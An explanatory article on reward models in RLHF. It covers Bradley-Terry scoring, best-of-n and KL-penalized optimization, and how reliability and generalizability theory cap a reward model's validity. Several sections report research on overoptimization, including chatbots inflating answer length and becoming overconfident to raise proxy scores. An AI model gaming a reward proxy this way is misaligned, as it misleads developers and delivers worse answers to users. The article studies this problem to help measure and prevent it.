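# How the reliability of a reward model limits how hard it can be optimized

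## What reward models measure and how they are optimized

A reward model is a program that takes a question and an AI system's answer and returns one number, which is higher for a better answer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use reward models in place of human judges because training a chatbot requires scoring far more answers than people could read. They collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

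Training against a reward model is one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it alongside teaching a model to follow instructions from worked examples and rewarding the model for answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Reward models are used for qualities that can't be checked mechanically, such as tone or whether an explanation helped the person who asked for it.

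### From pairs of answers to scores

The human judgements are usually choices between two answers to the same prompt, the text that a user types. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student asking how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer offers a polite apology with a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. An annotator prefers the first, and the dataset records only that preference, not how much better the answer was or why. Lambert notes that even when annotators rate answers from 1 to 5, developers mostly reduce the ratings to a winner and a loser.

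To get from wins and losses to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams. It gives each answer a score r and ties the scores to the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A wins half the time when the scores are equal, about 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and about 95% when it leads by three.

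The Bradley-Terry formula can be derived from a model of why judges disagree. In this model, each answer has a fixed value, each judgment adds a random error to that value, and the judge picks the answer with the larger sum. The formula follows exactly if the errors are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve). Normally distributed errors lead instead to a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 for psychological measurement. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain that applying the formula to human annotators assumes every answer has one true value, the same for everybody. It also assumes that annotators depart from this value only through personal biases whose differences follow the same distribution for every prompt and every pair of answers. Real annotators may not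 fit these assumptions, because two people may want different things from an answer or may disagree much more about some prompts than about others.

Preference datasets also contain very little data per answer, since each answer typically appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public ranking of 130 chatbots based on more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. A single win or loss is not enough to estimate an answer's score, so the reward model has to predict scores from features of the text, using what it learns from thousands of other pairs.

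In practice developers take a language model and attach a small final layer that outputs a single number. For each pair they compute the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and adjust the network to make the average loss as small as possible. The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score the same. It drops to 0.05 when the preferred answer leads by three points and climbs to 3.05 when it trails by three. Only the difference between two scores enters, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes nothing. A 7 for a poem and a 5 for some tax advice therefore cannot be compared, and the differences that matter are those among answers to the same prompt.

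### Two ways of selecting for a high score

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model, and it requires no further training of the chatbot. A developer samples n answers to a prompt, scores each with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimization of that score.

Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. The chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training updates the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, it produces the kind of answer that scores well on the first attempt. A now common version samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each one according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. For example, the RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, runs reinforcement learning against a freely available reward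 model, with a penalty on long answers.

Both methods need a measure of how far the optimized system has moved from the original, usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the optimized system gives an answer y with probability p(y) and the original system gives it with probability q(y), the KL divergence is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over the optimized system's answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical systems are 0 nats apart. A system that now gives only the top tenth of its old answers, in the same relative proportions as before, has moved log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

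For best-of-n a short calculation gives the distance. Rank everything the original system might answer from the lowest score to the highest, and let u, between 0 and 1, be an answer's place in that ranking. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning answers gives

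KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and 3.62 at n = 100. It grows slowly with n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used up to 60,000 answers per prompt and reached only about 10 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. Its simplest counterexample is a system with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Taking more draws can at most make the system give the better answer every time, which puts it log 2, or 0.69 nats, from its starting point, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is close when the same answer rarely appears twice among the n draws, which is a reasonable assumption for answers of a paragraph or more but a poor one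 for one-word answers.

In reinforcement learning, developers usually also use the KL divergence to limit optimization. They maximize the average score minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include such a term. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score. If one answer scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 7.4 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

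Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the correct order. That is true for best-of-n, which picks the same answer whatever the gaps between the scores. But Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that two reward models can agree on the order of every pair and still lead a KL-penalized system to different behaviour, because the exponential in its solution depends on the size of the gaps. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, so KL divergence is a fair measure of optimization pressure within one method but a bad one for comparing the two methods.

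### When the score and the quality part ways

Optimization raises the reward score because the procedure selects for it. Overoptimization is the stage at which the score still rises but the quality it was supposed to track has begun to fall. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimized chatbot may score well on new prompts too, but its answers have improved at something other than what people wanted.

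Answer length is a common example. People tend to prefer the longer of two answers, sometimes with good reason, since it may contain more information. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found only a slight preference for longer answers in three preference datasets, yet the reward models they trained on those datasets gave scores whose correlation with length ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. This correlation has proved hard to remove. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, and the best corrective method it tests lowers this only to 0.47.

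Selecting for a high score then means, in large part, selecting for length. When Singhal and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on a question-answering dataset, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments), and only 2% of the gain in reward remained once they compared answers of similar length. On two other datasets, 27% and 53% of the gain remained. They also replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a longer target length. On the question-answering data, simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting system's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the real reward model was used.

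When training against a reward model makes answers longer, any harm can be hard to see because longer answers are not always worse. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3 against a reward model and tested them before and after on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that corrects its scores for length. The smaller model's answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, and its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. On Arena-Hard-Auto, which the researchers ran without a length correction, the same model's score rose from 66.6 to 85.8, so the training would have looked successful on that benchmark alone. The larger model's answers also doubled in length, but its corrected score rose slightly, from 50.2 to 53.5. Because the models were tested only before and after training, the results don't show whether the smaller model's corrected score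 improved before it fell.

Penalizing length shortens answers, but it can also make them less accurate. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty while training a small Llama model, its answers expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. The reward model evidently had more than one kind of error, and penalizing one led the optimization to exploit another.

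### Score as quality plus error

The simplest way to reason about all this is to write the score as a sum:

S = X + E

Here S is the proxy score, which the developer optimizes. X is the answer's true quality, in the same units, and E is everything else that affects the score, such as a bonus for length, a quirk left over from noisy labels, or a phrase that happened to appear in many winning answers. Gao and colleagues use this sum, with E independent of X, as their simplest toy model of how optimization goes wrong. Independence is a strong assumption, because length, for example, may be associated with true quality up to a point and with padding after that.

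A standard reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so the error E is fixed for each answer but varies from one answer to the next. Selecting the highest-scoring answer therefore favors answers with positive errors. For example, an answer of quality 6 with an error of +2 scores 8 and beats an answer of quality 7 with no error. The more answers a developer draws, the more likely it is that the top answer ranks first partly because of a large positive E.

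If developers measured how widely E varies compared with X, could they work out when to stop optimizing, that is, the n or number of nats beyond which true quality starts to fall? Testing theory, the branch of statistics behind school examinations and psychological tests, has long studied selection based on fallible scores. For example, a university that admits the top tenth of applicants by examination mark takes some who were lucky on the day. The reliability coefficient is the theory's standard measure of how much luck affects the marks.

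Little of that work has reached the people who build reward models, who seldom cite even more closely related fields. Gehrmann's (2025) position paper, *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, compared research on reward models with research on evaluation metrics, the programs that grade generated text to monitor a system's performance. Reward models do nearly the same job. Yet in a sample of up to 300 papers per field and year from 2021 to 2025, citations from one field to the other made up fewer than 10% of the total, while reward-model papers gave almost 40% of their citations to their own field. These percentages are rough because Gehrmann sorted the citations by keywords in titles and abstracts. The paper also gives an example of reward-model researchers overlooking a useful metric. On the hard part of a reward-model benchmark for translation, a three-year-old metric with 550 million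 parameters picked the better Chinese translation 86% of the time, against 80% for the much larger GPT-4o, although it did clearly worse on translations into English. The benchmark's creators had written that hard translations called for more sophisticated mechanisms, but they had not tried a translation metric.

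## Reliability and the ceiling it puts on validity

Classical test theory goes back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman showed that errors of measurement make the correlation between two quantities look weaker than it is. Harold Gulliksen's *Theory of Mental Tests* (1950) and Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick's *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968) worked the theory out in full, and test developers still rely on it. Its basic equation is

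S = T + e

where S is the observed score, T the true score and e random error. This resembles the sum S = X + E, but T is not the same thing as true quality X. The true score is the average of the scores an answer would get if someone could repeat the measurement endlessly, for example by handing the same essay to one examiner after another. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that this average depends on what counts as a repetition, and that there is no single right choice. An investigator who changes only the examiner gets one true score for a student, and an investigator who also changes the essay topic gets another.

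*Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* gives one example in which averaging recovers the truth and one in which it does not. In the first, students toss a coin before each report of their age, adding a year for heads and subtracting one for tails. Every report is wrong, but the average of ten reports from the same student is close to the real age. In the second, workers sort newly hatched chicks by sex. The only possible mistake about a male chick is to call it female, so mistakes don't cancel out, and the average judgment of that chick falls between male and female however many workers look at it. Errors about chatbot answers can also be one-sided, for instance when most raters give long answers too much credit. If B is the part of the error that remains after averaging, then T = X + B, and the error E in the earlier sum is B + e.

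### From two measurements to a ceiling

Random error averages zero for every answer, so it has no correlation with the true score and the variances add: Var(S) = Var(T) + Var(e). Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores:

ρ = Var(T) / Var(S)

*Reliability* (Price, 2017) gives an example with ten invented test-takers. Their true scores have a variance of 9.66 and their observed scores have a variance of 11.75. The reliability is the ratio of the two, 0.82.

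We can't observe T directly, but Spearman got around this by measuring the same things twice. Two measurements are parallel if every answer has the same true score on both and if their errors are independent and have equal variance. Their covariance is then Var(T), because the errors contribute nothing to it. Dividing by the product of their standard deviations, which is Var(S) because the two are equal, gives a correlation of Var(T)/Var(S). This is the reliability, so anyone with two sets of parallel scores can compute it.

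A score correlates more strongly with its own true score than with a parallel measurement. The covariance of S and T is again Var(T), but the divisor is now sd(S) · sd(T), which leaves sd(T)/sd(S), or √ρ. Validity, the correlation of the score with true quality, takes one more step. As long as the random error is unrelated to X,

corr(S, X) = √ρ · corr(T, X) ≤ √ρ

since no correlation exceeds 1. A score with a reliability of 0.40 can't correlate with quality above 0.63. At 0.66 the limit is 0.81, and at 0.81 it is 0.90.

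If the yardstick contains random error as well, both reliabilities enter, and the result is Spearman's attenuation formula:

corr(S₁, S₂) = corr(T₁, T₂) · √(ρ₁ρ₂)

*Procedures in employment psychology*, a manual on hiring tests, applied this limit to tests that employers checked against foremen's ratings, which usually have low reliability. If the test has a reliability of 0.80 and the ratings 0.50, the observed correlation can't exceed 0.63, so an observed correlation of 0.50 is a good result. Dividing it by 0.63 gives an estimate of 0.79 for the correlation if both were measured without error.

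Lee and Harris note that researchers commonly judge automatic essay scorers by comparing machine-human agreement with human-human agreement. Human-human agreement is too low to serve as a ceiling. If two equally reliable humans correlate at ρ, a perfect scorer would correlate with either of them at √ρ, which is larger. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) uses this reasoning to derive its theoretical ceiling for essay scorers, the square root of the reliability of the marks the machine has to predict.

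### Averaging several raters

Averaging k parallel ratings leaves the true score alone and divides the error variance by k. Putting that into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910:

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If one rater has a reliability of 0.40, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.67 and the average of ten has 0.87. Each added rater raises reliability by less than the one before. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of meaning in language, the average of eight human ratings per item had a reliability between 0.72 and 0.84, depending on the condition. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.90 would take about 14 raters for items out of context and 25 to 29 for items in context.

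In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge scored the same 168 images. Pairs of people agreed only moderately, with an average weighted kappa of 0.53. (On this measure 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count more than small ones.) The judge agreed with individual people about as well, at 0.53 to 0.58, but it reached 0.73 against the majority, higher than any two people reached with each other. Part of that advantage arises because the majority is less noisy than any one person. If 0.53 is roughly the reliability of one rater, the same arithmetic gives the average of the four a reliability of about 0.82. A perfect judge would then correlate with that average at about 0.9, and a fifth person of the same standard at about 0.66. The AI judge's correlation was 0.70, slightly above the fifth person's and well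 below the perfect judge's.

The Spearman-Brown formula covers only independent errors. Averaging does not reduce an error that all raters share, because that error belongs to B and therefore to the true score. Lee and Harris point out that bias, if it enters a reliability coefficient at all, adds to the true-score variance and raises the coefficient. In a hypothetical case, true quality has a variance of 1, a shared preference for long answers (unrelated to quality) has a variance of 0.25, and one rater's random error has a variance of 1.25.

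| Raters averaged | Reliability | Ceiling on validity (√ρ) | Actual correlation with quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

With twenty raters, almost all the remaining error comes from their shared preference for longer responses, and hiring more raters with the same preference won't reduce it. A developer who looked only at the raters' reliability would miss this error and think the measurement nearly perfect.

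### Turning agreement into reliability

Preference datasets contain choices between two answers, so a developer can observe how often two raters choose the same one. Estimating reliability from this agreement rate requires a model of the raters' errors. Suppose the true difference in quality between the two answers, D, is normally distributed with mean zero across all pairs. Each rater perceives D plus their own normal error and picks whichever answer seems better. The two perceived differences are then parallel measurements of D, and their correlation is the reliability, ρ.

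The raters agree when their perceived differences have the same sign. To find how often that happens, picture a random arrow on a flat sheet, equally likely to point in any direction, and two lines that cross at an angle whose cosine is ρ. The arrow's shadows on the two lines behave like the two perceived differences. Their signs differ when the arrow falls within one of two wedges, each as wide as the angle between the lines, and the chance of that is arccos(ρ)/π. The chance of agreement is what remains:

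P(agree) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, and so ρ = sin(π · (P − 1/2))

A perfect scorer measures D exactly. Its measurement correlates at √ρ with what one rater perceives, so replacing ρ with √ρ gives the rate at which the scorer would match that rater. The table gives this rate for three rates of agreement. Its last column instead assumes that a rater is equally likely to be wrong on every pair.

| Two raters agree | Reliability of one rater | Perfect scorer matches one rater (normal error) | Perfect scorer matches one rater (constant error rate) |
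| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 63% | 0.40 | 72% | 75% |
| 73% | 0.66 | 80% | 84% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 86% | 89% |

These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they depend on the formula's assumptions. If the raters share a bias, they agree more often, so the calculated reliability partly reflects the bias. If they want different things from an answer, the formula counts their disagreement as error. It also assumes that there are no ties and that all raters are equally careful.

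*TripScore* (2025), which built an automatic scorer for travel plans, used the constant-error model with three possible verdicts. Pairs of annotators agreed 71.7% of the time, from which it calculated that a typical annotator matched the true verdict 83.9% of the time. Its scorer agreed with the annotators on 60.3% of cases, or 68.9% after correction for their errors. The model's prediction of how often all three annotators would agree closely matched the observed 59.0%. This match is weaker support for the model than it seems, because 71.7% agreement between pairs guarantees a three-way figure of at least 57.5%, whatever the pattern of errors.

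The ceiling on how often a perfect scorer can match a rater depends on how the raters' errors are spread across pairs. If a rater gets a pair right with probability r, two raters agree on it with probability r² + (1 − r)². For a given overall rate of agreement, the average r is highest when r is the same for every pair, so the constant-error column is an upper limit. At the other extreme, raters are always right on some pairs and guess at random on the rest, and a perfect scorer matches a rater only as often as two raters match each other. So if raters agree 73% of the time, the ceiling is between 73% and 84%, provided their errors are independent and they do no worse than chance on any pair. The normal model gives 80% because it concentrates the errors on close pairs. Sun and colleagues made a similar choice for their simulated annotators, citing work in psychology. They set the chance of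 a correct label to σ(βΔr), where Δr is the gap in quality and β sets how careful the annotator is.

### Noise in test labels and noise in training labels

Rater noise limits a reward model's measured accuracy. Under a normal model of rater judgments, if two raters agree 73% of the time, a perfect reward model matches one rater's choices about 80% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a reward model that matches 70% of that rater's choices picks the truly better answer about 76% of the time.

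A reward model that learns from such raters may still get past 80%. Suppose 30% of training labels are wrong at random, and a kind of answer would win 95% of its comparisons if every label were right. With the errors it wins 68%, which is still well over half, so a model with enough examples still learns to score it higher. But the noise increases the number of examples needed. Random flips at a rate p shrink every preference's distance from 50% by a factor of 1 − 2p. Since sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many for the same precision, or about six times as many when p is 30%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Im and Li (2025) that moderate noise need not prevent effective learning if the data are well structured.

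Experiments mostly support this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) randomly flipped labels in several preference datasets and found that reward models' accuracy hardly changed until about 30% of the labels were wrong. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of them mislabeled. Its scaling curves had the same form as with clean labels, though the fit was slightly looser, and the paper suggests that noisy labels require more samples before the pattern becomes clear.

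However, accuracy can miss the effect of label noise because it depends only on which answer scores higher, and noise also changes the gaps between scores. With 30% of labels flipped, a pair whose scores should differ by three points has the win rate of a pair that differs by 0.76, and a one-point gap shrinks to 0.37, so the larger gap is now only about twice the smaller one instead of three times. This change in relative gap size matters for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but not for best-of-n. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* also found that noise changed the models' confidence but barely affected their accuracy.

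The argument also assumes plenty of data, but developers have a limited amount. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) made the labels noisier in a simulation while keeping the network and training procedure constant. On clean test data, regret (the quality lost by following the learned reward instead of the true one) rose with the noise. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) is more worrying because the usual test did not reveal the damage. Noisy preferences made the behavior learned from the reward much worse, but test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with an accuracy of 0.995 led to worse behavior than others with less training data and an accuracy of 0.985. The learned rewards matched the true one on examples like those in their training data, but reinforcement learning then moved the system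 away from those examples.

Real reward models also don't always average their labels as theory predicts. If annotators split evenly on a pair of answers, the two answers should get nearly equal scores. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models separated the answers in such pairs about as widely as in pairs where annotators agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label. The features of the text evidently weren't enough for the models to identify which pairs divide people.

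Errors that depend on features of the answers are a different problem, because more data makes a reward model learn them more exactly. If raters give long answers slightly too much credit, length predicts the labels, and a model that fits the labels perfectly will reward length. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, makes the general point that reliability analysis can't detect consistent errors and that two judges may agree because they share a bias. If a judge favors whichever answer comes first, the developer can turn that bias into noise by randomizing the order. Randomizing can't do the same for a preference for length, because length is part of the answer itself.

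### Repeating a measurement that always gives the same number

A person who marks the same answer twice may give it two different marks, but a standard reward model gives it the same score both times. The model's correlation with itself is therefore 1, however good or bad its scores are. Lee and Harris discuss this problem for automatic essay scoring. Having the students write a second essay doesn't solve it, because their performance varies too. Lee and Harris suggest training the scoring program twice on separate sets of marked essays and comparing the two versions' scores on new essays, though they doubt this would be equivalent to a study of human raters.

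*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) estimated the reliability of neural networks that predict how authentic an image looks to people. It trained several copies of each network independently and measured how well their predictions agreed on 137 test images. It combined this reliability with that of the human ratings to get a ceiling of √(r_human · r_model) on the correlation between the network's predictions and the ratings. This is Spearman's attenuation formula with the underlying correlation set to 1.

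Which errors count as random depends on what the developer changes between trainings. A new random seed changes the network's starting values or the order of the examples, but both copies still learn from the same labels, so any accidental pattern in those labels counts as part of the true score. If the second copy is trained on new labels from the same raters, those accidental patterns count as random error, and if the raters are new too, the first group's peculiarities also do. Suppose copies of a reward model that differ only in their seed correlate at 0.95, and copies trained on separate labels correlate at 0.80. The ceiling on validity is then 0.97 using the first correlation and 0.89 using the second. The lower figure is more useful to a developer who wants to know how much the scores depend on the particular labels collected.

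When a developer optimizes against a single reward model, the model's errors stay fixed, even those that retraining would change. The developer could cancel some of these by training several copies of the model and averaging their scores.

### The same scorer on a narrower range of answers

Reliability belongs to a scorer and a population together. If the things to be scored become more alike while the error stays the same size, error makes up more of the variance and reliability falls. Let Σ and R be the standard deviation of the scores and their reliability in a wide group, and σ and r the same quantities in a narrower one. Equal error variance means that σ²(1 − r) = Σ²(1 − R), and therefore

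r = 1 − (Σ²/σ²)(1 − R)

*Procedures in employment psychology* has the same relation in the form σ/Σ = √(1 − R)/√(1 − r).

Suppose raters score answers from a mixture of weak and strong chatbots, and the scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.80. The total variance is 100, of which 20 is error. The same raters then score answers from a single chatbot, and the standard deviation drops to 6. The total variance is now 36, of which 20 is still error, so the reliability is 0.44. The ceiling on validity falls from 0.89 to 0.67. If the raters were choosing between pairs, their agreement would be 80% on the mixed answers and 65% on the single chatbot's by the arcsine formula, although they are just as careful as before. A high agreement rate on a dataset of easy contrasts is therefore a poor guide to training, where a reward model ranks several answers that one chatbot gives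 to one prompt.

The formula is an approximation because the size of errors can vary along the scale, and Lee and Harris report that many studies have found that it does. The formula also fails if the narrower group is selected by its scores. In classical test theory, random errors average zero in any group of test-takers except one selected for high or low observed scores, and best-of-n selects answers for high scores. How well the scores still track quality among the selected answers depends on the shape of the error distribution as well as its variance.

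## Separating the sources of rater disagreement

Classical test theory puts all random error into one term, e, but two raters may choose different answers to the same question for several reasons. One may like long answers more than the other does, or may have been tired, read the guidelines differently, or favored whichever answer came first. These causes need different remedies. For example, asking the same rater again a week later helps with tiredness but not with a preference for long answers.

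Generalizability theory splits e into parts, one for each cause. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed the theory in the 1960s and published the first comprehensive account in 1972. Richard Shavelson and Noreen Webb wrote a short primer in 1991, and Robert Brennan has written much of the later literature.

### Splitting the error term

*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains the method with an invented study of writing ability, in which students write essays on several topics and several raters mark every essay. Topics and raters are both facets, which are conditions of measurement that could have been different. One rater's mark for one essay is the sum of the student's general ability, the difficulty of the topic, the severity of the rater, the interactions among these, and a residual. An interaction is an effect specific to a particular combination, such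 as when a student writes unusually well about one topic or a rater likes one student's style more than other raters do.

The effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the marks. An analysis of variance estimates each component.

| Source of variance | One topic, one rater | Average over three topics and two raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Topic | 0.06 | 0.02 |
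| Rater | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Student by topic | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Student by rater | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Topic by rater | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Residual | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Each value in the last column is the component divided by the number of topics if it involves topics, by the number of raters if it involves raters, and by both if it involves both. The residual counts as involving both. In psychometrics, estimating the components is called a generalizability study, and using them to calculate how reliable the scores would be with other numbers of topics and raters is called a decision study.

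How much of this variance counts as error depends on how the investigator will use the marks. If only the ranking of the students matters, a hard topic or a severe rater doesn't affect the result, because every student loses the same amount. Relative error therefore includes only the residual and the interactions that involve students, which total 0.09. The generalizability coefficient is the student variance divided by the sum of the student variance and the relative error, 0.25/0.34, or 0.74. If the level of the mark matters, as with a pass mark, the effects of hard topics and severe raters also count as error. This absolute error is 0.12, and using it in place of the relative error gives the dependability coefficient, 0.25/0.37, or 0.68.

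The Spearman-Brown formula can't separate these sources. It predicts that doubling the number of topics from three to six would raise the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.85. Brennan's calculation gives 0.82, because the same two raters still mark everything, so the student-by-rater variance doesn't shrink.

The coefficient also depends on the universe of generalization, which is the range of conditions the investigator wants the conclusion to cover. A student's average over that universe is the universe score, which replaces the true score. A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand in for many others that would have served as well, and fixed if the investigator would use the same conditions every time. Suppose a second investigator plans to always use the same three topics. Being good at those topics is then part of what the test measures, so the student-by-topic variance of 0.05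 moves from error to universe score. The coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88 with no change in the marks, because the conclusion now covers only those three topics.

### Telling apart answers to the same prompt

A developer collects preference labels to tell answers apart, and the facets are the rater, the occasion, the wording of the guidelines and the order of presentation. Differences between prompts are not signal, because only comparisons between answers to the same prompt matter. Answers to easy questions may usually be better than answers to hard ones, so scores that reflect only difficulty could look reliable across a dataset without helping anyone choose between answers to the same question.

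Suppose average quality has a variance of 3 between prompts, answers to the same prompt have a variance of 1, and error adds another 1. Reliability is then 4/5, or 0.80, across the whole dataset, but only 1/2, or 0.50, among answers to one prompt. Sun and colleagues show that two answers to different prompts are expected to differ more in reward than two answers to the same prompt, so reliability is likely to be lower within prompts in many datasets. In an extreme case, *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), annotators judged the emojis that several language models had chosen for 290 sentences. Differences between sentences accounted for 18.8% of the total variation in ratings, and differences between models accounted for 0.7%.

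A rater's severity cancels out when the same rater judges both answers. Write rater r's score for answer a as

S(a, r) = μ + A(a) + R(r) + I(a, r) + e(a, r)

where μ is the overall average, A the answer's universe score, R the rater's general leniency, I the answer-by-rater interaction and e the residual. Subtracting the same rater's score for answer b leaves

S(a, r) − S(b, r) = [A(a) − A(b)] + [I(a, r) − I(b, r)] + [e(a, r) − e(b, r)]

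and R(r) is gone. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a judge who awards 4s and 5s where another gives 2s and 3s, although the two rank everything identically. This does no harm when each judge compares answers directly. It does matter if one judge rates the first answer and another judge rates the second, because the difference in their leniency then looks like a difference in quality.

A rater's taste for particular features remains in the difference between two answers' scores. If a rater likes a confident tone and only one of the answers is confident, I(a, r) − I(b, r) favors that answer. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), one annotator preferred the output of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they respond, in 70–80% of comparisons on most qualities. Another annotator, when giving an overall preference, chose the reasoning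 models only 37% of the time. Agreement among annotators was barely better than chance, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The contrast between these two people is only suggestive, but it shows how annotators who are each fairly consistent could still agree very little.

If each rater sees each pair only once, an odd choice could reflect carelessness or a lasting reaction to that particular answer, and the analyst can distinguish the two only by asking the rater to judge the same pair again. A taste for a general feature is easier to detect because it affects choices across many pairs. Someone who likes long answers, for example, tends to choose them throughout, so the analyst can fit a model of that rater's taste to some pairs and test it on others without repeating any.

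### More raters or more ratings

A decision study can tell a developer how to spend a labeling budget. Suppose a generalizability study of answers to the same prompt has found a variance of 1.0 for answers, 0.4 for answer by rater, 0.1 for answer by occasion and 0.5 for the residual. The answer-by-occasion part is whatever makes an answer look better to everyone on a given day, such as a news story that makes its example seem apt. With n_r raters who each score every answer on n_o occasions,

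coefficient = 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.4/n_r + 0.1/n_o + 0.5/(n_r · n_o))

| Design | Relative error variance | Coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rater, once | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| One rater, four times | 0.550 | 0.65 |
| Four raters, all on one occasion | 0.325 | 0.75 |
| Four raters, each on a different occasion | 0.250 | 0.80 |
| One rater, unlimited occasions | 0.400 | 0.71 |
| Unlimited raters, one occasion | 0.100 | 0.91 |

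Three of these designs use four ratings per answer, and their coefficients range from 0.65 to 0.80. The Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.80 for any four ratings, which is correct only if each rating comes from a new rater on a new occasion. With a single rater, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.71, however many times that person rates the answer, because repeated ratings don't average out the person's taste. The variances here are invented. The coefficients would be the same for the difference between two answers, because taking the difference doubles every variance.

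If the effects are normally distributed, the arcsine formula from classical theory predicts from the same variances that two raters working on different days will choose the same answer 67% of the time, and that one rater will repeat a choice 75% of the time. A developer can therefore roughly estimate how much taste contributes to disagreement by comparing how often raters agree with each other with how often they repeat their own choices.

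Few preference datasets include repeated judgments by the same person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge a total of 75 pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. By the arcsine formula, 68% corresponds to a reliability of about 0.54 for one person's preferences, which limits how much different people's preferences can agree. This estimate is rough because, with only 75 comparisons, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%. The data also can't be used to measure how much differences in taste add to disagreement, because each pair was judged only by the person who had asked the question.

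*Two Emojis of Difference* carried out a full decision study. Differences in the annotators' general leniency accounted for 29.1% of the random variance, the item-by-annotator interaction for 22.9%, and the residual for 32.6%. The paper calculates that reaching a coefficient of 0.8 with the existing 290 sentences would take 27 annotators, and reaching 0.9 would take 70. With three annotators, adding sentences could never raise the coefficient to 0.8, because part of the error shrinks only when annotators are added. Dropping one of the three annotators could move the same model from first place to last. The figure of 27 is uncertain because three annotators are too few to show how much annotators in general differ.

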